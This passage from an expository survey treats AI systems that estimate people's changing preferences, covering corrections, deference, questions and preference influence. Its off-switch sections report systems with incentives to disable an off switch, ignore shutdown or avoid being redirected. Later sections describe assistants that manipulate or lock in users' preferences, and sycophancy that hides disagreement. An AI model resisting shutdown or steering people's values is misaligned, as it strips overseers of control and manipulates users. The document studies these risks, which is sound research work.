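Each comparison came up twice within a session as well as in different sessions, which allows one further test. If a person's utility and attention stay constant, they should change their answer as often within a session as between sessions. More frequent changes between sessions would mean that something about the person had shifted, although it could be their mood rather than their values. The stability score that Keswani and colleagues use combines both kinds of repetition, so it can't show this difference.

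The right remedy also depends on why people's answers changed. Giving recent answers more weight helps if their values have changed, but it makes the estimate worse if they have only become tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices don't reveal why a particular person changed, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

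## Correcting an out-of-date estimate: feedback, questions and deference

A system that can communicate with a person can learn from more than their choices. It can ask what they want, and they can object when it gets something wrong. But such a system usually asks only when it is unsure, and just after the person's utility changes, it is still confident in an estimate that is now wrong.

### Known uncertainty and confident error

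Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, distinguish "known uncertainty" from being "confidently wrong". A household robot with no record of someone's favourite drink can tell that it should ask. If its memory lists Coke but the person now prefers Sprite, it brings Coke without asking.

In the running example, suppose an assistant asks a question whenever it is less than 75 percent sure which option the person prefers. With a new person it starts at even odds, so it asks before its first pick. After the flip, a rational estimator with h = 0.01 needs five choices on the average path before its confidence in the old utility drops below 75 percent. With h = 0 and a history of 100 choices, it needs almost 100 new ones. Until then, the assistant picks the wrong option every time without asking.

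Language models can miss a change even when they have the new information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the early-2026 models tested, passed 55.2 percent of the tests. In scenarios where both remarks concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, it recognised the change 92 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 30 percent of the time when the user's request assumed the old fact.

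Storing the new remark isn't enough to correct the estimate either. When a new remark arrived, one memory system retrieved the outdated entry in 60.5 percent of cases but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries for updating.

### What one correction can achieve

Liang and colleagues analyse a system that acts in T rounds while the user's preferences change at most K times. They consider rounds in which the system detects no ambiguity and so asks no questions. If it never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to T in the worst case, but if it updates fully on the first correction after each change, it makes at most K errors.

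The proof of the first result uses two actions, A, which is right before the change, and B, which is right from then on. The change is equally likely to come in any of the T rounds. Without feedback, nothing the system observes depends on when the change happens, so it loses nothing by fixing its whole sequence of actions in advance. In round t, A is wrong with probability t/T and B is wrong with probability 1 − t/T. The best plan is to choose A for the first half of the rounds and B for the second, which produces T/4 errors on average. Over 1,000 rounds that is 250 errors, compared with one for a system that learns from its first correction.

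The proof doesn't cover a system that asks questions even when it is sure. A system that checked the preference every 50 rounds would ask 20 questions in 1,000 rounds and make at most about 50 errors per change. So the system needs fresh evidence about the current preference, but that evidence doesn't have to be a correction.

Questions have a separate role in the theory, which is to resolve known uncertainty. Suppose a fraction γ of rounds is ambiguous, and the system asks k questions in each of them. If each answer cuts the probability of a wrong action by a factor of m, the expected number of errors is at most of the order of

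K + γT / mᵏ

If the utility changes 3 times in 1,000 rounds, 20 percent of the rounds are ambiguous, and each ambiguous round includes one three-way question, the total is about 70 errors, almost all of them in the ambiguous rounds.

The bound of K errors depends on corrections revealing the right action without noise. In the running example, one choice shifts the log-odds by only 1, whereas one noise-free correction is conclusive.

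Suppose instead that 5 percent of the person's feedback is mistaken, so they sometimes object to a right pick or accept a wrong one. A system that switches after every objection then picks wrongly in about 5 percent of rounds, even if the preference never changes. That is about 50 errors in 1,000 rounds, and the number of errors again grows in proportion to time.

A rational estimator with h = 0.01 would wait for a second objection before changing its estimate. One objection lowers its confidence from 99 percent to 84 percent, and a second lowers it to well below 50 percent. Waiting leads to at least two errors per change, but mistaken objections mislead the system only two or three times in 1,000 rounds. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in a related problem, predicting a noisy quantity whose average jumps. Each jump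 can add a loss that grows with the logarithm of T, because the learner needs time to detect the change and estimate the new average.

Even an accurate correction can mislead a system that applies it too widely. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user whose favourite drink is Coke rejects it because she prefers tea when she is sleepy. A system that recorded tea as her new favourite would be wrong once she was no longer sleepy. People also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, so someone who hasn't realised that their utility has changed won't object.

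### The four-phase experiment

Liang and colleagues tested their system, PAHF, on two simulated tasks. In one, a household robot fetched objects or put them away for 40 users. In the other, a shopping assistant chose one of three products for each of 20 users, or bought nothing. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Language models also played the users, except that a fixed program judged the purchases. Each task had four phases:

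1. The system starts with an empty memory and learns the users' preferences from feedback.
2. It handles new requests without any feedback, as a test.
3. The users' preferences change, and the system receives feedback on the requests from phase 1 again.
4. It takes another test without feedback, under the new preferences.

PAHF could ask one question before acting and received a correction after a mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct actions in the two tests.

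| System | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household task, the system that could only ask questions did worse after the change than a system with no memory at all. Although it was often wrong in phase 3, it rarely asked anything, because its memory seemed to contain an answer to every request. The result was almost the same with the newer GPT-4.1 as the assistant (35.1 percent, against 44.8 without memory). Corrections accounted for nearly all of the recovery. Adding questions to corrections gained only half a point after the change, which is within the margin of error.

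Out-of-date memories did less harm in the shopping task, where the question-only system scored twice as high as the one without memory. This is probably because the researchers systematically inverted the household preferences but reshuffled the shopping preferences at random, which would leave some old memories correct.

The experiment nearly builds in the assumption that corrections are noise-free. In a sample exchange, the simulated user explains that they used to prefer herbal tea and now prefer coffee. Real users may just sound annoyed, or correct the wrong thing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does only basic filtering and has no method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

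### Waiting for approval

Corrections made after an action come too late if it can't be undone. A system can instead propose an action and wait for the person to approve it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this is worthwhile. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

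If the person always allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better as long as the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the person will block the action only in the bad cases. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person and does worse by waiting if they make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore find that such a robot has a reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational.

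The same reasoning applies to a change in utility. Suppose an action used to be worth +1 and is now worth −1 if the person's utility has reversed, which the system thinks has probability q. When asked, the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The expected values are

acting: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

waiting: (1 − q)(1 − ε) − qε = 1 − q − ε

Waiting is therefore better only if the person is less likely to be mistaken (ε) than the system's estimate is to be out of date (q). The table assumes that the person is mistaken 5 percent of the time. It also shows how far objections shift the system's beliefs under Bayes' rule.

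| Assumed probability of reversal q | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Probability of reversal after one objection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 28% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 68% | 98% |

A system with q = 0 has ruled out change, so it treats every objection as a mistake, however often the person repeats it. If q were even one in a million, five objections in a row would convince it that the person's utility had changed. This assumes the person's errors are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the situation may repeat the same mistaken objection five times.

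The decision depends on the system's estimate of q, which may be much too low. If the true probability of reversal is 20 percent and the system estimates it at 2 percent, the system acts without waiting. Acting is then worth 0.60 to the person on average, while waiting would have been worth 0.75.

ε also varies with the person and the decision. A logistic chooser with u = ±1 errs 27 percent of the time, so if they answered questions as erratically as they choose, waiting would be better only for q above 0.27. With u = ±3 they would err less than 5 percent of the time. The model therefore favours deference most where the person cares most about the outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

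Later work qualifies the result for rational people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI system each see only part of the situation, the system can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the system leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then not always.

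The system also has to use its uncertainty correctly. An article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a robot that is 60 percent sure a customer wants a delivery at home and 40 percent sure they want it at the office. If the robot acts only on its current best guess, it counts home delivery as success and office delivery as failure. Meeting the customer could only lead to the robot being redirected to the office, so it would take a detour to avoid them.

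One remedy is for the robot to learn how people want a task done as well as what result they want, since the customer would object to being avoided. Another is to define its goal as whatever the customer's utility turns out to be, given all the evidence, including evidence still to come. With that goal, going straight home is worth 0.6, and meeting the customer first is worth almost 1.

### When disobedience helps

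A person's objection is sometimes a mistake, so a system that always obeys will sometimes do worse than it could. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in each round, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and decides whether to obey. They prove that, if its model is correct, the ideal Bayesian robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn their preferences.

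All of this assumes that the preferences are fixed. Suppose the person in the running example gives 100 orders before the flip and 100 after it, following the logistic rule throughout. An assistant that always obeys repeats the person's mistakes and loses about 54 units. An assistant that infers a fixed utility from the orders loses very little before the flip. After the flip, it overrules the person for about 100 orders, most of them correct, and loses about 100 units. An adaptive estimator with α = 0.1 would lose only about 9 units over the whole period. Disobedience helps as long as the estimate is up to date, but in this example the assistant that assumes a fixed utility does worse than the one that always obeys.

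Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal when the robot's model left out some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err towards too complex a model. Allowing for changes in the person's utility fits this advice, because it adds a possibility that may turn out to be unnecessary.

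They also propose a way for the robot to detect that features are missing. It obeys for an initial period and, for each order, estimates the person's preferences from that order alone. If the best action under these estimates often differs from the one ordered, the robot's model can't explain the orders, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise. But the check runs only at the start, so it can't detect a later change in utility. To do that, the robot would have to keep comparing new orders with its predictions.

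Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that no such check protects against every error. A robot might fail to distinguish a better action from a worse one. It would predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period and carry out the worse action from then on.

Carey also constructs a case in which a programming error reverses a sign in the system's reward function. The faulty system is sure that a disastrous action is good, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. A wrong prior, such as one that rules out any change in the person's utility, can have the same effect. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown commands whatever the rest of the system has concluded. The system must also have no incentive to bypass this module, which Carey's further examples show is hard to guarantee.

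### When a question is worth its cost

A system could avoid confident errors by asking before every action, but people would soon answer carelessly or turn it off. If each question lowers the person's utility by c, waiting for approval is worth 1 − q − ε − c, and it is worthwhile only when q exceeds ε + c.

Agents can get most of the benefit of asking questions while asking fewer of them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions per task. The burden on users fell by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. The researchers measured burden by counting questions and adding penalties for those that were hard to read or unnecessary. Checking each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13 percent.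 This memory covered only a single session, in which answers rarely go out of date. Over months, the same check could block a question that would reveal a change.

Other methods ask only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on simulated household tasks. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar rule matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds in four kinds of task. But these methods calculate the benefit from the system's own beliefs. If q is zero, the answer can't change the decision, so the calculated benefit is zero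 and the system never asks.

So q has to stay above zero, and it should rise with the time since the last evidence. If utility flips with probability h per pick and the person last confirmed their preference n picks ago, then

q = (1 − (1 − 2h)ⁿ) / 2

With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, q exceeds ε after 6 picks, so a free question becomes worthwhile then. If asking loses 0.1 units, it becomes worthwhile after 18 picks. With h = 0.001, the figures are 53 and 179 picks. All four figures are for an assistant that sees no choices in the meantime. They understate the value of asking, because an answer also improves later picks.

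How much a mistake matters depends on whether the person can undo it. Suppose the action costs the person L units, rather than 1, if their utility has reversed. Ignoring the cost of the question, waiting is then better if

qL / (1 − q) > ε / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, waiting is justified only if q exceeds 34 percent when a mistake is easy to undo (L = 0.1), but the threshold drops to 0.3 percent when a mistake is very serious (L = 20). A system that is unsure whether its estimate is current can therefore choose a reversible action and see whether the person objects. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method used this approach in a question-answering test. When users could correct an answer afterwards, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including the corrections.

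An observer who still sees some of the person's choices can also ask the person a question when prediction errors cluster. The trigger could be PEARL's running average of recent errors or the CUSUM tally of Bs against As. In the running example, an assistant that asks when the tally reaches 3 does so about 5 choices after a flip on average, and asks a needless question once every 59 choices when nothing has changed. With a threshold of 4, it takes about 7 choices to react and asks needlessly once every 175. The threshold can be much lower here than for changing the estimate outright, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary question instead of a run of wrong picks.

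## When the estimate influences the person

An assistant's actions can change the preferences it estimates. Suppose someone prefers running to swimming, but their knee is getting worse. Swimming would now suit them better, and their preference gradually shifts as running starts to hurt. Their assistant still has the old estimate, so it keeps planning runs, suggesting races and finding articles about running. If this makes running more attractive to them, they will choose it more often than they otherwise would, and those choices will seem to confirm the old estimate.

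### A person and a system that both lag

Tomašev and colleagues model this loop. Let c be the utility difference that would suit the person's circumstances, u the person's actual utility difference, and û the system's estimate of it. Without random fluctuations and the influence of other people, the model is

u(t+1) = u(t) + a(c(t) − u(t)) + s(û(t) − u(t))

û(t+1) = û(t) + α(u(t) − û(t))

Here a is the rate at which the person adjusts to their circumstances, α is the system's update rate, and s is how strongly the system pulls on the person. Tomašev and colleagues call s "alignment strength" because they assume an assistant that sticks closely to its model of the user also influences the user more. The system observes u directly, so the model leaves out the noise in people's choices.

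Suppose circumstances change steadily, so that c moves by v per step. In the long run, u and û move at the same speed, which determines how far each one lags:

1. The estimate moves by v per step only if α times its distance from u equals v. The system is therefore v/α behind the person.
2. The person's utility moves by v per step only if a × (the person's lag) − s × v/α = v. The person is therefore (s + α)v/(αa) behind their circumstances.
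3. Adding the two distances puts the system (s + α + a)v/(αa) behind the circumstances.

With the paper's default values, s = α = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the person's lag is 40v, compared with 20v without the pull. The gap between person and system is 10v in both cases. The next table gives the lags for a = 0.05 as multiples of v, or equivalently in steps.

| Pull s | Update rate α | Person behind circumstances | System behind circumstances | System behind person |
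|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 120 | 170 | 50 |

Without the pull, the system's lag is the sum of the person's delay and the observer's, as before. The pull adds to both lags but leaves the gap in the last column unchanged, and that gap is all the system can measure when it checks its estimate against the person. The estimate can therefore be close to the person's utility while both are far behind. If c falls by 0.01 per step, then with the default values the person's utility is 0.4 too high, but the estimate differs from it by only 0.1. Asking the person wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would sincerely report their current preference.

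The same fractions apply to a sudden change. If c jumps and then stays constant, the person's mean delay is (s + α)/(αa) steps and the system's is (s + α + a)/(αa). Suppose c flips from +1 to −1. With the default values, the person starts to prefer B after 25 steps, compared with 14 without the estimate's influence, and the estimate changes sign after 36 steps, compared with 25. The person and the system differ most around step 10, by only about 0.35, but the person is then still 1.4 units away from what would suit them.

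People may also learn about their circumstances partly through the assistant. In an extension of the model, a fraction φ of what the person perceives comes from the system's estimate. This weakens the person's own adjustment from a to a(1 − φ) and strengthens the pull toward the estimate from s to s + φa. If φ is one half, the person's lag in the default case rises from 40v to 90v.

### Simulated shocks and value lock-in

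Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden shocks, by default in a population of 1,000 people, each with an assistant. Each person's values have 60 dimensions instead of being a single u, and they also move towards the average of the person's neighbours in a social network. The paper defines utility as a score of how well the values of the person and the assistant fit the circumstances. The assistant's fit counts for more when the person uses the assistant more.

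In the main test, the values that suited everyone's circumstances shifted by 0.8 units in a random direction. For someone who had been perfectly adapted, this would cut the score from 1 to about 0.28. The researchers counted the steps until the population's average score recovered to 90 percent of its level before the shift.

Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and was especially slow when the pull was above 0.25 and the update rate was below 0.1. The formula for the mean delay shows why. With a pull of 0.3 and a = 0.05, the person's mean delay is 140 steps if α is 0.05 and 40 steps if α is 0.3.

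A harsher test used a shock of 1.5 units and compared pulls of 0.1 and 0.5 over 150 steps. The population with the weak pull recovered quickly, but the one with the strong pull stayed badly adapted. It also kept using its assistants, because in the model people's use of an assistant depends only on how well they agree with it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and they use *value lock-in* to mean that a system's pull keeps people at outdated values. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it flatters the user and so hides the remaining disagreement.

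But the lock-in in these simulations is temporary, though recovery is slow. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any shock eventually dies away in their basic model. For a single pair with the default a and α, a pull of 0.5 leaves 37 percent of the gap open 120 steps after the shock, when the run ended. A pull of 0.1 leaves 6 percent. A much longer run should have shown the first population recovering too.

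All of these results come from simulations of assumed dynamics. Tomašev and colleagues chose the values of s and a and did not measure them in real users. They cite evidence that AI systems influence people, such as a study in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average for at least two months. This study shows that an AI system can change people's views, but not that assistants pull people back towards their earlier views.

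The basic model may also overstate the harm of the pull. Any positive pull lowers the score under steady drift, but the model's assistant only holds the person's values back. A real assistant might point out that swimming is easier on the knee, which would amount to raising a. The model also assumes that adapting to circumstances is always good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to earlier values could protect people when society changes for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights.

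They propose weakening the pull whenever the person is far from what their circumstances call for. In their simulation, this lets the person adapt, but if α stays low, the estimate remains near the old values and draws the person back once the pull recovers. Raising α at the same time largely prevents this. Both adjustments depend on the distance between u and c, which a real system can't observe, so it would need an indirect signal.

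### When retraining settles and when it swings

In this model, a higher update rate always shortens the lag, and after a shock the person and the system approach the new values without overshooting. The system pulls people only towards values they recently held. With other kinds of influence, fast updating can also make the estimate swing back and forth, which is a risk besides noise.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads. A developer repeatedly collects the data that people produce while the current model is in use, then retrains by fitting the best new model to those data. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining gives the same model again.

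There may be no such model. In one of their examples, the prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. An adaptive estimator with α = 0.1 would do much better, because it would end up moving between 0.45 and 0.55, close to the best possible prediction of ½.

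Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data change when the model's parameters change. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. Its minimum curvature is γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge. It can also fail, however weakly the model influences the data, if the loss has no minimum curvature or its slope can change abruptly.

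For an observer who estimates the chance of A by minimising squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. This means a one-point change in the estimate must change the person's actual chance of choosing A by less than one point. Suppose instead that the person tires of whatever the assistant suggests, so each extra point in the estimate lowers their chance of choosing A by 1.5 points. If the stable estimate is 50 percent and the current one is 60, repeated full retraining moves the estimate to 35, then 72.5, and soon it swings between 0 and 100. An estimator with α = 0.1 would remove a quarter of the remaining error with each update.

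If the person follows the suggestions instead, the estimate catches up more slowly but doesn't swing. If their chance of choosing A moves half a point towards the estimate for every point of error, the half-time with α = 0.1 is 14 choices instead of 7.

Although these examples favour gradual updating, Perdomo and colleagues' proof that small-step updates converge requires an even tighter limit on ε than their proof for full retraining. Their framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover people whom the system has permanently changed. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same idea of stability but assumes that people respond to the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

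Even if retraining settles on a model, that model may not have the smallest error. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, predicting an outcome makes it more likely. With suitable numbers, retraining settles on a model that predicts a 62.5 percent chance, which is exactly the true chance when that model is used. A model that predicts 66.7 percent is too high, because it raises the true chance only to 63.3 percent. But its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 instead of 0.2344), because the higher prediction makes the outcome less random.

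A system that minimises prediction error can therefore benefit from making people more predictable. In the running example, an observer who always predicts the preferred option is right 73 percent of the time if u is ±1 and 95 percent of the time if u is ±3. Strengthening the person's preference would improve the observer's accuracy whether or not it helped the person. The theory of stable models doesn't address whether people benefit. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the theory makes smoothness assumptions about how people's data respond to a model and doesn't focus on people's own utility.

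### Why a system may gain by shifting preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses systems whose actions change what people want. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each step, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have a similar objective.

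Using Bob's initial preferences instead avoids this result, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way and will convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Regular retraining may not help, because a converted Bob will say that he wants more of the same. Even a perfect estimator with no lag would report that preference.

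Acting on initial preferences can also put people in situations they turn out to hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write and keeps him writing after he has come to dislike it.

Shortening the planning horizon can remove some of these incentives, since converting Bob has no net benefit within two steps. But it can create others. A system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for users losing trust and leaving.

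Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a serious objection to each.

| Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards shifting them to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it invites manipulation |
| The person's at the start | Can lock them in or make them miserable later |
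| Those they would have developed without the system | Rules out helping them to develop better ones, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence on preferences forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person's at the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that someone judges to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push the person away from that set |
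| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than with no system | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to show that each answer can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They also don't prove that a ninth answer is impossible. But the examples assume that the system knows every preference a person could have and exactly how its actions would change them, so the difficulty remains even if the estimate is perfect and never late. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

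### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people and treats alignment as the problem of steering that influence. It proposes that a system should improve the person's wellbeing only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

- The system must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person must be able to endorse the outcome afterwards.
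- The system may shift the person's preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Of the proposed limits, the one on influence applies most directly to value lock-in. It compares the person's preferences with those they would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, with c falling by 0.01 per step, the default pull keeps the person 0.2 units away from where they would otherwise be. Comparing the person with their own past would not reveal this, because the pull makes them change less. The proposal also limits the sum of these distances over time, and under a constant pull during a long drift, that sum would eventually exceed any fixed limit. However, the formula for the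 speed limit restricts the distance from the baseline at each step, not how fast the preferences change.

Choosing a baseline is a value judgement. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. It also accepts that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when the person's current path involves addiction or discrimination, because leaving them alone would then be harmful.

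The endorsement constraint relies on the person's final preferences, so a system could satisfy it by changing those preferences. The limit on influence restricts how much the system could change them. The constraint on keeping options open applies only when the system's estimate is uncertain, so it may not restrain the system just after the person's utility changes, when the estimate can be wrong but have low uncertainty.

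*Constructive Alignment* objects to the last of Carroll and colleagues' eight answers because inaction always passes that test. The paper's own constraints allow more, but only because they require someone to decide how much influence is acceptable. The paper doesn't specify how large the limits should be or how to measure the distance between preferences, and it doesn't test the constraints on a system.

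### When a slow response protects what a system has learned

People can also influence the system's behaviour. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions each time, and only copies of the agent that took the rewarded action reproduce. One type of agent counts how often each action has earned a reward in each situation, and chooses each action about that often. If people supply the rewards, this agent comes to make the same tradeoffs they do, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization.

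The agent then moves to a training environment that rewards only task completion. If people rewarded good conduct 100 times in a situation, the agent needs 100 task rewards before it chooses the task at least half the time, and if they rewarded it 1,000 times, the agent needs 1,000. The plain average of a person's choices has the same delay. An agent with a constant update rate of 0.1 switches after at most 7 task rewards, however long people trained it.

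The slow response helps here because the new environment rewards the wrong behaviour, but an agent with the same long memory would be just as slow to follow a legitimate change in what people want. The protection is also weaker than the switching times suggest, because the agent starts breaking the rule well before its usual choice changes. With one decision checked each time, an agent with 100 conduct rewards is more likely than not to break the rule within 12 task rewards, and an agent with 1,000 is more likely than not to do so within 37.

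A built-in prohibition never weakens, but it can't adapt if it is mistaken. If people reward the forbidden action 5 percent of the time, then on average all copies of the agent die out after 20 encounters with the situation. That result depends on the harsh selection rule, under which a single reward for the forbidden action eliminates every copy that didn't take it.

Brennan and colleagues derive these figures for an idealised agent and test related effects only in small neural networks. They also stress that an agent can learn good conduct from its environment only if the environment rewards such conduct. If an assistant had already changed which tradeoffs its users reward, it would learn the changed tradeoffs just as readily.
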